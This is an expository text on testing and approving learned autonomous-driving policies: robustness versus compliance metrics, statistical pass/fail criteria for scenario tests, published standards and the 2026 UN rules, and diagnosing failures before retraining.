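Most searches look for crashes, but *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) looks for small changes that make a vehicle choose a worse route although nothing unsafe happens. For example, a vehicle may detour around two traffic cones at the edge of a lane even though it has plenty of room to drive straight on. The vehicle still complies with every safety requirement, so only task performance suffers.

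Decictor starts from a scenario in which a person has confirmed that the vehicle takes the best route. It then adds, moves or removes cones and other vehicles, but keeps them out of the area that the original route needs during a two-second window. The original route is therefore probably still possible and the best. When Cheng and colleagues replayed the original drive in the changed scenarios, the vehicle could complete it in 97.9% of them.

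To compare the routes, the program divides the map into squares 2 metres wide and lists the ones each route crosses. It then divides the number of squares the routes share by the total number crossed by at least one of them. If the result is 0.6 or less, the program counts the routes as different. For example, if the original route crosses 20 squares and the new one replaces five of them with five others, the routes share 15 of 25 squares, which is exactly 0.6, so the program reports a worse decision. If the routes are still similar, it continues with the changes that most affected the vehicle's path, speed, acceleration or heading. It discards runs with a crash or an unfinished route because existing tools already find those.

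Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0, a modular driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in six scenarios. They ran each method ten times per scenario, with four hours per run. The table gives the average number of worse decisions found, summed over the six scenarios. The researchers checked the results by hand and confirmed a case only if they all agreed that the new route was worse.

| Method | Worse decisions found | Confirmed by people |
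|---|---|---|
| Decictor | 63.9 | 38.7 |
| Random choice among harmless changes | 35.4 | 20.9 |
| Random changes without that restriction | 16.7 | 9.5 |
| BehAVExplor, the crash-finding tool that found the most | 17.2 | 8.4 |

Restricting the changes to harmless ones doubled the number of cases found, and the guided search nearly doubled it again. The search found three times as many cases as random choice when the vehicle turned left, but only 15% more when the vehicle drove straight across an intersection.

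About 40% of the cases Decictor found failed the human check, so the automatic count overstates the problem. Some alternative routes may have been just as good, and requiring unanimous agreement probably excluded some genuine cases too. The researchers also judged their own tool's output, although they applied the same rule to competing tools.

The route comparison ignores speed. A vehicle that drives its usual route at half speed because of a roadside cone still crosses the same squares, so it passes if it finishes in time. To detect such delays, a tester would also need to compare travel times. The tests gave Apollo exact object positions, so they measure how its planning responds to a cone, not whether its cameras would detect one. The same procedure would work for a learned planner, since Decictor needs only the recorded drive.

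## How compliance and robustness differ

A vehicle that detours around two harmless cones breaks no safety requirement, but it fails a test of robustness. Conversely, a policy that has never learned to recognise traffic lights breaks a safety requirement but can pass a test of robustness to fog, because it runs as many red lights in fog as in sunshine.

Compliance and robustness results can differ because they come from different comparisons. To measure compliance, a tester compares the vehicle's behaviour with a requirement set before the test, which takes one run. To measure robustness, the tester compares the policy's behaviour in changed conditions with its behaviour in the original ones. This takes at least two runs but does not strictly need a requirement, because the run in the original conditions is the baseline.

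### The comparisons as formulas

Researchers who train image classifiers have written these comparisons as formulas, which Régnier and colleagues include in their survey of defences against deliberately altered images. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label, and *f*(*x*) the probabilities the classifier assigns to the possible labels. An attacker may replace *x* with any image *x*′ that differs from it by at most a small amount ε.

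| Formula | What it compares | Counterpart in a driving test |
|---|---|---|
| Loss(*f*(*x*), *y*) | The answer for the original image with the correct answer | Nominal compliance |
| max KL(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) | The answer for the altered image with the answer for the original | Robustness |
| max Loss(*f*(*x*′), *y*) | The answer for the altered image with the correct answer | Compliance under perturbation |

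"Loss" measures how wrong an answer is, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. "Max" means only the altered image with the worst result counts. The classifier that always gives the same answer gets a perfect 0 for robustness.

The training method TRADES minimises the error on the original image plus λ times the robustness term. If engineers set the weight λ too high, training favours a classifier whose output hardly changes with its input. Standard adversarial training instead minimises the error on the altered image, so the classifier has to be correct as well as consistent.

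### Three invented policies

Suppose three policies each drive 100 scenarios as stored and then the same 100 in heavy rain. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Policy | Nominal runs passed | Runs in rain passed | Retention ratio | Failures, nominal and in rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 94 | 0.98 | 4 and 6 |
| B | 98 | 61 | 0.62 | 2 and 39 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 50 and 50 |

If the vehicle has to drive in rain, A is the best choice, because it fails 6 runs there, against 39 for B and 50 for C. A tester who looks only at nominal compliance will choose B instead, and one who looks only at the retention ratio will choose C. Testers should therefore report compliance under perturbation, with nominal compliance next to it, rather than the ratio alone.

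A ratio of 1.00 doesn't show that C drives the same way in rain. C may fail the same 50 scenarios with and without rain, or rain may change the verdict in half of the scenarios, with 25 going from fail to pass and 25 from pass to fail. The tester has to compare the runs pair by pair to find out which happened.

LBC, the weak agent with the highest overall ratio in the tests by Omeiza and colleagues, is a real counterpart to Policy C. They also ran CARLA's built-in traffic agent, which gets exact positions from the simulator. They gave it no robustness score, but its ratio would be 1.00 for every sensor fault because it uses no sensors. Its driving score was only 26.7 out of 100.

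Consistent behaviour can also be a fault. A vehicle that drives at 30 m/s, reacts within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 90 metres to stop. If fog reduces visibility to 50 metres, it has to slow to about 21 m/s to be able to stop for a stationary car. A policy that keeps driving at 30 m/s behaves consistently but no longer drives safely. The policy should remain compliant when conditions change, and it often has to drive differently to do so.

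### How much a satisfaction margin reveals about perturbations

The satisfaction margin comes from a single trace, so it measures compliance. It also gives some information about changed conditions, because it defines a neighbourhood of similar traces that all get the same verdict. Tuncali and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Fainekos (one of the group) and Pappas. It applies to failures too. If a run misses a requirement by 1 metre, shifting the trace by half a metre won't turn it into a pass.

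In the cut-in with a gap of 15 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the policy that reacts after 0.35 seconds meets the requirement "gap ≥ 2 m" with a margin of 1.17 metres. At that closing speed, the policy could react up to 0.117 seconds later and still pass. The margin can also be converted into other changes the policy could tolerate.

| What changes | Nominal run | Limit at which the margin is zero |
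|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.35 s | 0.467 s |
| Initial gap | 15 m | 13.83 m |
| Closing speed | 10 m/s | 10.57 m/s |
| Braking | 6 m/s² | 5.26 m/s² |

Only one factor changes in each row. But rain can delay the reaction and weaken the brakes at the same time, which leaves less margin for each. With braking of 5.5 m/s², for example, the policy can tolerate only 0.04 seconds of extra delay.

Suppose the camera detects the other car late in the rain, and the policy reacts after 0.9 seconds. The vehicle closes 9 metres before it brakes and would need another 8.3 metres to match speeds. The total of 17.3 metres exceeds the 15-metre gap, so the vehicle hits the other car with a speed difference of 5.3 m/s. At impact, the gap is 3.5 metres smaller than at the same moment in the dry run. This difference is three times the margin, so the trace is outside the range in which the verdict was guaranteed.

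The mathematics of the margin is still correct, but it applies to distances between traces, and the tester changed the weather instead. To use the margin here, the tester has to know how far the rain moves the trace.

Paired runs can show whether a pass in one condition is likely to hold in another. Suppose a tester runs 200 randomly chosen cut-ins in both dry weather and light rain, and the rain never reduces the gap by more than 0.6 metres. A dry run that passes with a margin of 1.17 metres will then probably pass in light rain too. This is not certain because, at 95% confidence, larger reductions could still occur in up to 1.5% of such cut-ins.

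The size of a policy's margin therefore doesn't prove that the policy is robust or fragile. A policy that always keeps 0.3 metres more than the required gap will still pass in rain if the rain moves its trace by only 0.1 metres. Another policy may keep 3 metres more than required in dry weather but crash in rain because it doesn't detect the other car.

### Abrupt changes in learned policies

The step from margins to robustness would be safe if a small change in conditions could only cause a small change in behaviour. Mathematicians express this as a Lipschitz condition:

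|*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₂)| ≤ *L* × |*x*₁ − *x*₂|

The output may change by at most *L* times the change in the input. Suppose engineers could prove that each extra millimetre of rain per hour delays the policy's reaction by at most 0.02 seconds. The 0.117 seconds in the cut-in would then be enough for almost 6 extra millimetres per hour, if the brakes worked as well as on a dry road.

Engineers rarely have such a bound for a learned policy. Régnier and colleagues report that neural networks learn input–output relations with considerable discontinuities, or jumps. Some training methods limit *L*, but the limit has to be low enough for the conditions in question, and a bound of 1 second of delay per millimetre of rain would be too high to be useful here.

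Tuncali and colleagues show how irregularly an object detector's errors can change with the appearance of a scene. They tested a detector on scenes that differed only in the type of car, its colour and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers. The detector found both the car and the pedestrian when the car and trousers were blue, but missed the car when both were white. With a different type of car and both colours still white, it found the car but missed the pedestrian, so no simple rule such as "it misses white cars" describes these errors.

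A margin in metres can't account for a change in a car's colour. Repainting a car doesn't move it, so both runs start from the same positions, and the traces separate only once the policy responds differently. The tester therefore has to vary colours and vehicle types directly. Tuncali and colleagues use covering arrays, which are short lists of tests in which every combination of, say, two parameter values occurs at least once. Four parameters with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine tests are enough to include every pair of values. An error that occurs only when three particular values coincide may still go unnoticed.

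Ordinary street furniture can also greatly change how a vehicle drives. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a search program to move bins, benches, trees and other roadside objects in a simulator. The program followed rules based on official guidelines for placing such objects, so the streets looked normal to people. The driving system Apollo, which uses neural networks for perception, broke 15 of the 24 traffic laws that the researchers could test. In most cases it hesitated or failed to move on. In one, a harmless arrangement of bins led it to treat a red light as green. Because the program searched for bad arrangements, the study does not show how often they occur in real streets.

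Some perception errors don't affect the vehicle's path. Tuncali and colleagues point out that closed-loop systems tolerate some errors, so an attack that fools one component may have little effect on the whole vehicle. An engineer can calculate from the margin how long the policy can miss another car and still pass. In a simulation with 20 steps per second, a policy that misses the car for two steps in the cut-in reacts 0.1 seconds late and passes, but one that misses it for three steps reacts 0.15 seconds late and fails. To find out how long such lapses last, the engineer has to perturb the scenario.

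Margins are useful for deciding which runs to perturb first. Runs that barely pass in nominal conditions are likely to fail under mild perturbations. But the tester should also perturb some runs with large margins, because an abrupt change can make any of them fail.

### How standards and papers define robustness

Published definitions differ mainly in whether a policy like C, which fails half its runs in any weather, counts as robust.

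The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". C meets this definition for rain, since its level of performance stays at 50%. The report has separate terms for compliance. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements, and validation means confirming this for the requirements of a particular use.

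The report's test procedure, however, combines compliance and robustness. The tester first states robustness goals, metrics and decision criteria, then runs the tests and decides whether the system met the goals. ISO/IEC define robustness as a comparison of the system with itself but have testers judge the result against a stated goal. Of the three policies, only A meets a goal of "at least 90 passes in rain", while both A and C meet a goal of "a retention ratio of at least 0.95".

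A related standard, ISO/IEC 25059, replaces "performance" with "functional correctness". According to arc42, a website on software quality, software engineers generally use "performance" for speed and efficiency, while AI researchers use it for how well a system does its task. The new wording makes clear that the system's answers have to be right. But the standard still requires a system only to "maintain its level", which is easy if that level is low.

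A draft third part of the ISO/IEC neural-network series defines a stricter property, stability, as the ability to produce the same output when the input changes in specified ways. This suits a classifier, which should recognise a stop sign in any light, but it is often wrong for a driving policy, since a vehicle that correctly slows down in fog is not stable in this sense. The second part (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers mathematical proofs and treats stability as one of several properties, alongside sensitivity, relevance and reachability.

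*Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in the online systems engineering encyclopaedia SEBoK, includes definitions that lead to opposite conclusions about C. Jackson defines robustness in terms of withstanding external demands without degradation or loss of functionality. C does not degrade, so it is robust in this sense. A 2010 standard defines robustness as the degree to which a system "can function correctly" with invalid inputs or in stressful conditions. By that definition, C is not very robust, since it functions correctly in only half of its runs.

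Schnitzer and colleagues use both meanings in one paper. They first describe a lack of robustness as insufficient performance in adverse conditions, and later as unreliable behaviour when operating conditions change. C has the first problem but not necessarily the second.

Omeiza and colleagues include compliance in their definition of robustness. An agent is robust if it sustains its performance under disturbances "without infractions of traffic rules or collisions". None of the three learned agents they tested met that definition. InterFuser, for example, completed 52.2% of the route on average in the disturbed runs, but its average driving score was only 34.5. A driving score can be lower than route completion only if the agent committed infractions. LBC and NEAT also had driving scores below their route completion.

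Their definition is all-or-nothing, but their ranking is graded, because it uses the average score under disturbance. The same principle would rank A first among the three invented policies.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act also combines the two ideas. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness, which implies an outside standard, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, which means comparing a system's performance at different times. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system and its surroundings. The article gives no figures, so somebody has to decide what level is appropriate. It applies to cars only indirectly, because the EU approves vehicles under separate rules.

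### Is robustness just compliance in more scenarios?

Those separate rules suggest a simpler view, that testers need no separate concept of robustness. Régnier and colleagues report that the 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles has requirements for driving in nominal traffic, in critical situations, at the limits of the ODD and after a failure. None of these requirements mentions AI. On this view, a cut-in in fog is just another scenario. If the vehicle has to cope with fog, testers should add foggy scenarios and check whether it complies.

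Much of this is right. A perturbed scenario is a concrete scenario like any other, and the safety of the people in the other car depends on whether the vehicle stops, not on its retention ratio. Robustness to a fault can also be written as a safety requirement. Tuncali and colleagues do this with a formula that forbids a collision soon after a sensor has failed to detect a visible object for a certain time. The simpler view also avoids the mistake of rewarding policy C.

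If testers add the rain runs to the nominal ones and report only the total, they lose information. Policy B passes 98 nominal runs and 61 in rain, or 159 out of 200. Another invented policy, D, passes 80 and 79, which is also 159. Both comply in 79.5% of runs, but B's engineers should work on driving in rain, whereas D has a general problem that rain hardly affects.

The combined figure also depends on the mix of conditions. If 5% of runs are in rain, A fails 4.1% of all runs and B only 3.9%, so B looks better. If 10% are in rain, A fails 4.2% and B 5.7%. Someone who knows how often it rains in the ODD can choose the right mix to estimate the overall failure rate, but that rate still would not show that B fails 39% of its runs in rain.

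Reporting compliance separately for each condition solves both problems but doesn't establish what caused a failure. Tuncali and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their formula. A collision shortly after a sensor fault suggests a connection, but the vehicle might have crashed anyway. To check, the tester has to repeat the run without the fault. If the vehicle still crashes, the fault was not necessary for the crash.

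ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, depends on the same kind of comparison. It uses the term "triggering condition" for a specific condition that sets off hazardous behaviour. Régnier and colleagues explain that a scenario is acceptable without this condition and fails with it. Foggy runs alone cannot show that fog is a triggering condition, because the same scenarios may also fail in clear weather.

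Testers can also compare the policy with its own behaviour where nobody can write a suitable requirement. A program can easily check for a crash, but Cheng and colleagues note that there is no clear criterion for whether a vehicle has taken the best route in a new scenario. They therefore compare the vehicle's route with the one it took in the original scenario. This works only if the original route was good. If the vehicle had already taken an unnecessary detour before anyone added a cone, repeating it would look like robust behaviour.

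Testers who prefer to treat robustness as compliance in more scenarios can keep most of this information if they link each perturbed run to the matching nominal run. They can then count how many verdicts changed from pass to fail and from fail to pass, and rerun a failed scenario with one condition removed at a time.

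## Deciding whether the model passes

A tester may have thousands of results from dozens of scenarios, but a regulator needs a single pass-or-fail decision, so someone has to decide how many failures are too many. This is hard because a safe policy may fail occasionally, and a dangerous one may complete a short test without failing.

### A limit for each kind of scenario

In MUSICC, the tester checks the prescriptive rules first. Since one breach fails the whole system, the verdict depends on the number of runs. Suppose a policy breaks such a rule once in 10,000 runs. A test has a 3% chance of revealing a breach in 300 runs and a 63% chance in 10,000. The regulator therefore has to fix the number of runs in advance, or developers who do fewer runs will pass more easily. Myers and Saigol leave open whether a regulator should ever accept a system with a known flaw.

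If the policy breaks no prescriptive rule, the tester moves on to the risk-based rules. For each severity level, the regulator sets a tolerable rate λ, the number of events at least that severe that a functional scenario may cause per hour of driving. The database supplies the exposure *e*, which is how often the scenario occurs per hour. The acceptable share of bad outcomes is then

acceptable share = λ / *e*

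The table applies this to three scenarios, with a tolerable rate of one serious collision per million hours. All the numbers are illustrative. The last column gives how many runs, all without a serious collision, are needed to show with 95% confidence that the policy is within the limit.

| Functional scenario | How often it occurs | Acceptable share of serious collisions | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
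| Cut-in | Twice an hour | 1 in 2 million | 6 million |
| Another car runs a red light | Once in 100 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Wrong-way driver | Once in 10,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 300 |

A policy is allowed a higher failure rate in rare situations because the same rate adds less to the risk per hour there. Within each row, the concrete scenarios have to follow their real-world frequencies, but the tester can choose how many runs each row gets. Myers and Saigol suggest more runs for the demanding rows.

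The limit applies to each functional scenario separately, so its strictness depends on how the database divides up the scenarios. If the database stores cut-ins from the left and from the right as two scenarios, each occurs once an hour and the acceptable share doubles to 1 in a million. The policy can then cause twice as many serious collisions in cut-ins as before and still pass. With 50 functional scenarios, the total could reach 50 serious collisions per million hours without exceeding any single limit. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the list of scenarios before choosing λ, or by adding a limit on the total.

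### What ten million runs can show

Myers and Saigol give the example of a scenario that occurs on most journeys. They set the acceptable share of high-severity outcomes at 1 in 10 million, derived from the UK's rate of fatal crashes. Over the tester's 10 million simulated runs, a policy exactly at this limit would have one high-severity outcome on average, and the chance of exactly *k* such outcomes is e^(−1)/*k*!.

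| Severe outcomes in 10 million runs | Chance of exactly this number | Chance of this number or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The tester can start by assuming that the policy is unsafe and look for evidence that it is safe. Even a test with no severe outcomes is not enough here, because a policy at the limit would produce that result 37% of the time, far above the usual 5% threshold. The tester would need about 30 million runs without a severe outcome to reach that threshold.

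The tester can also assume that the policy is safe and look for evidence against it. Myers and Saigol give P = 0.18 for two severe outcomes, but this is the chance of exactly two. The test should use the chance of two or more, which is 0.26. Their conclusion that two severe outcomes prove nothing still holds. Rejecting safety at the 5% level would take at least four, since a policy at the limit has three or more 8% of the time.

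Which policies pass depends heavily on whether the tester starts by assuming the policy is safe or dangerous. If the tester assumes safety and rejects a policy only after four severe outcomes, a policy with twice the tolerable rate passes 86% of the time, and one with five times the tolerable rate still passes 27% of the time. If the tester assumes danger and requires 30 million clean runs, a policy that is twice as safe as required fails 78% of the time. Assuming danger makes more sense for approval because, as Myers and Saigol point out, failing to prove that a vehicle is unsafe does not prove that it is safe.

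For very rare outcomes, that may require more runs than is practical. Myers and Saigol suggest two other ways to gain some confidence. Developers can add a simpler program that checks the main system's decisions and enforces limits that are easy to verify. Testers can also count less serious events, such as reduced safety margins, on the principle that minor accidents become more common along with major ones. This principle is less reliable for a learned policy, which could keep generous gaps but occasionally fail to detect a car, and so crash despite having few minor events.

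### Three hundred runs, fifty scenarios

More common failures can be tested with a manageable number of runs. If a policy failed in 1% of runs, the chance of 300 independent runs without a failure would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure raises this upper limit to 1.6%, and three failures raise it to 2.6%, although the observed rate is then 1%.

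A database contains many scenarios, however, and each one gives chance another opportunity. Suppose a policy is just within the limit in 50 scenarios, and the tester checks each with a test that wrongly rejects such a policy 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92

On average there will be 2.5 false alarms, so if a single rejection were enough to fail a policy, nearly every policy that just meets the standard would fail. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each scenario then gets a threshold of 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. But this also makes real problems harder to detect. In the ten-million-run example, the tester would need six severe outcomes instead of four to reject the policy.

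The tester can also rerun every flagged scenario with new random runs and reject the policy only if it fails again. This reduces the chance of a false alarm across the 50 scenarios to about 12%. The tester has to announce the rule in advance and allow only one repeat.

If the tester instead assumes the policy is unsafe and requires proof of safety in all 50 scenarios, no correction is needed to protect the public. A policy that is unsafe in one scenario has at most a 5% chance of passing that scenario, however many others there are. But good policies become likely to fail. Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate, and passing a scenario takes 300 runs without a failure. A policy that fails only 0.1% of the time in every scenario has a 74% chance of passing any one of them, but almost no chance of passing all 50.

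More runs solve this problem. With 1,000 runs per scenario and up to four failures allowed in each, the same policy has an 83% chance of passing all 50 scenarios. A policy whose failure rate is at the 1% limit has only a 3% chance of passing any one scenario. The whole test takes 50,000 runs, which is feasible in simulation.

### A licensing test and a crash rate

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Michigan, proposes a Driver Licensing Test for failures in particular scenarios and a separate Driving Intelligence Test for overall risk. An independent organisation would run both without needing to know how the driving system works inside.

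The Driver Licensing Test has 14 scenarios, which represent 71.5% of the crashes in the kind of urban traffic the vehicle is meant for. For the cut-in scenario, the researchers extracted 11,701 examples from recorded traffic. They calculated how hard a vehicle would have to brake in each possible case and compared this with how hard human drivers brake in cut-ins. The test leaves out cases that require almost no reaction and cases in which a crash is unavoidable. It covers the rest with a grid that is denser where the risk is high.

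The vehicle drives each case three times, and a collision in any run fails the case. One failed case fails the scenario, and one failed scenario fails the whole test. Even under this strict rule, three runs can miss an occasional failure. A policy that crashes in 10% of runs of one case passes that case 73% of the time.

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation. It passed six of the 14 scenarios according to the paper's results table, though the introduction gives the number as eight. The table below shows some of the scenarios.

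| Scenario | Cases passed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 40 of 40 | Pass |
| Pedestrian on a crossing | 50 of 50 | Pass |
| Cut-in | 32 of 46 | Fail |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 7 of 33 | Fail |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 0 of 51 | Fail |
| All 14 scenarios together | 499 of 723 | Fail |

Some failures were in easy cases. In one, a pedestrian started to cross 14.7 metres ahead, but the system did not brake until it was very close to the pedestrian, and then braked at no more than 2.5 m/s².

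The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate instead. The vehicle drives laps of a simulated test town among many other road users, and a program makes those road users perform dangerous manoeuvres more often than in real traffic. Importance sampling then corrects the estimate for the extra dangerous manoeuvres. After about 3,500 laps, the estimate for Autoware.Universe was 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan.

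The exact ratio is doubtful. The system received the true positions of all objects, so the test left out perception errors. The count also includes collisions below 5 mph, which human drivers may not always report. Liu and colleagues validated their simulated traffic by showing that its crash rate nearly matched Michigan's, but this is weak evidence because they had used the Michigan crash data to set how often simulated drivers become inattentive. Still, these problems are unlikely to account for a factor of 1,000.

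The laps also revealed faults that the fixed scenarios had not. In one small roundabout, the vehicle got stuck after replanning its path to avoid another car, but only when the two were in particular positions. The researchers calculated the crash rate without the laps in which the vehicle got stuck. This is reasonable for estimating crashes, but a full report would have to list those laps under task performance.

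Liu and colleagues also tried the licensing test on a real Tesla, which passed all ten cases from two scenarios. They rightly describe this as a demonstration, because ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% even if the cases were a random sample.

### How an average hides a bad scenario

Autoware.Universe passed 69% of the cases in the licensing test, but none of the 51 in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane. If the testers had added 277 more car-following cases and the system had passed them all, its overall pass rate would have risen to 78%.

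Weighting each scenario's result by its exposure, as in the StreetWise estimate of risk per hour, removes this dependence on the choice of cases. But the weighted total can still be low when a policy has a serious weakness in a rare scenario. Suppose a policy has a serious collision in 30% of encounters with wrong-way drivers and in no other scenario. If such encounters occur once in 10,000 hours, the policy causes 30 serious collisions per million hours. A regulator who allows a total of 50 per million hours would accept it. Under MUSICC's method, with a limit of one per million hours for each scenario, the policy's rate in the wrong-way scenario is 30 times the limit. If a tester ignored exposure and ran 1,000 simulations of each of 50 scenarios, the policy would pass 99.4% of runs.

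The verdict should depend on both the limit on total collisions and the limits for individual scenarios. The total might be enough if we knew exactly how often each scenario occurs, since the public cares about how many collisions happen, whichever scenario they come from. But the frequency of wrong-way drivers is hard to measure and varies from place to place. If they are twice as common in one region, this policy causes 60 serious collisions per million hours there instead of 30, and exceeds the limit on the total as well. A weakness concentrated in one scenario is also easier to find and fix than the same number of collisions spread over fifty.

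### Where robustness enters the verdict

Neither part of the Michigan proposal tests fog or faulty sensors. The vehicle drives in daylight and dry weather and gets exact object positions in simulation. A tester who wants the verdict to cover such conditions can treat them as extra scenarios, set a separate threshold for them, or use the results as supporting evidence. The best choice depends mainly on whether anyone knows how often the condition occurs.

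Natural conditions inside the ODD are usually best tested as extra scenarios. If 1% of driving takes place in dense fog and cut-ins are as common there as elsewhere, a cut-in in fog occurs 0.02 times per hour. With a tolerable rate of one serious collision per million hours, the acceptable share of cut-ins in fog that end in a serious collision is 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 2 million for all cut-ins. The share is higher in fog because those cut-ins are rarer. But testing fog separately splits the cut-in scenario in two, so the regulator should divide the tolerable rate between fog and clear weather rather than apply the full rate to each.

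If nobody knows how often mud covers a third of a camera lens, the tester can't calculate an acceptable share of failures. A separate threshold still works, such as requiring the policy to comply in at least 95% of cut-ins with the lens partly covered. To show this with 95% confidence, the tester needs 59 runs with no failures or 93 with one. The compliance threshold doesn't come from a calculation of risk, so the regulator has to justify it in some other way. It should apply to compliance under perturbation rather than to the retention ratio.

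Failures found by a search program, or by altering individual pixels, fit neither method well, because both techniques look specifically for failures. They are most useful as supporting evidence. An engineer can investigate each failure and, if its cause could occur on the road, turn it into a scenario with an estimated frequency. However, a developer might dismiss every awkward result as unrealistic.

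Guidance that the engineering association SAE has proposed for new UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, shows how to prevent this. The manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause of any collision involving the driving system during real-world or confirmatory testing. If the system contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show before approval how it has dealt with the causes. Regulators could apply the same rule to avoidable collisions found by a search.

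### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's new rules for fully autonomous vehicles leave most of the choices in this section to the manufacturer. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They are UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States.

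Neither text automatically became binding law that day. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. But Regulation 185 is still a draft in the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than one fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of the global regulation into national law. A country that cannot do so must give the World Forum its reason in writing.

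The summary of the global regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists four main duties for manufacturers:

- They need a safety management system, meaning a set of company procedures for controlling risk throughout the vehicle's life.
- They have to test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
- They have to write a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system can safely do the whole job of driving.
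- They have to monitor vehicles in use and report what happens.

At the World Forum's meeting in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is very different from Regulation 157, which has a cut-in formula.

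Under such rules, scenario tests become evidence for claims in the safety case. A manufacturer might claim that the policy avoids preventable collisions in cut-ins and support this with the number of runs, the failure rate and its upper limit. The manufacturer also has to show that the simulator is credible and that the scenarios cover the ODD, which a pass rate alone can't establish. For coverage, the European Commission proposed guidance that lists the operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules, and states that none of these is enough alone.

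The authorities can also run confirmatory tests. Another of the Commission's proposals would allow these tests to take place in simulation, with scenarios inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. Assessors could then test robustness, for instance by adding fog up to the manufacturer's declared limit and then slightly beyond it. The vehicle should still drive safely inside the ODD, and an assessor would want to see whether the system recognises when it has left its permitted conditions and responds safely.

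An automated driving system (ADS) must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under a British proposal in the draft guidance (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026), manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply this level of safety, either by using a reference driver or by describing the required behaviour. Two manufacturers could therefore choose different reference drivers and reach different verdicts on the same collision, just as the two performance models in Regulation 157 already give different verdicts.

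Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, raised this problem in its comments on the draft. It accepts the comparison with a human driver as a starting point but says objective criteria are also needed. It also warns that a safety case could become mere paperwork without independent review. The risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the agency mostly intervenes after vehicles are on the road. For monitoring, Consumer Reports wants companies to report the miles driven with the system active, because crash counts mean little without that figure.

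The Michigan tests would address the first two objections better than a safety case alone, since an independent tester runs fixed scenarios and applies a published rule. But they cover only some of the scenarios in the ODD, and a developer could train a policy on the 14 known ones. They also include only one scenario about traffic law, stopping at a red light. A safety case can use much wider evidence, but the assessor must judge its quality. The regulator can combine the two approaches by requiring every safety case to include the results of such a test, and by setting the limits and the number of runs.

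The UN's experts are still working on how the rules should apply to learned policies. In an October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan lists concerns about driving systems that consist of a single AI model. Their decisions are hard to inspect, their behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the main problems first, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules. The difficulty of finding root causes also affects SAE's proposal, because a manufacturer that can't explain why its policy crashed will struggle to show that it has fixed the problem.

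## Retraining the model and testing it again

Developers need to know what to change before they retrain a policy that has failed. The training data may contain too few examples of the situation, the reward may favour the wrong behaviour, or the requirement may be wrong. Developers can often identify the cause from the traces, but not from the pass rate alone.

### Finding the cause in the traces

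It makes sense to check the requirement before retraining, because a policy trained to satisfy a wrong rule will drive worse. Engineers can run a careful reference driver in the same scenario and see whether it breaks the rule too. Suppose a policy fails to restore a headway of 1.8 seconds within 15 seconds of a cut-in. If the trace shows that the vehicle kept opening the gap and other cars kept moving into it, the policy did nothing wrong, and the requirement should restart the 15 seconds for each new car.

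The simulated traffic can also be at fault for a collision. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driving system openpilot, describes a vehicle that stops on time but starts moving again late, so a replayed car hits it from behind. The way to fix this collision is to make the simulated traffic react to the vehicle rather than to retrain the model.

If the requirement and the traffic are sound, engineers can compare the training rewards of the failed trace and a compliant trace of the same scenario. Suppose the reward gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 20 points for a time to collision below 1 second. A policy that breaks the requirement by braking late, but gets 30 metres further than one that brakes in time, scores 10 points more. More training in cut-ins would only reinforce late braking, so the designers have to change the reward. If the compliant trace scores higher, the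 policy hasn't learned the better response, and more training in that scenario may help.

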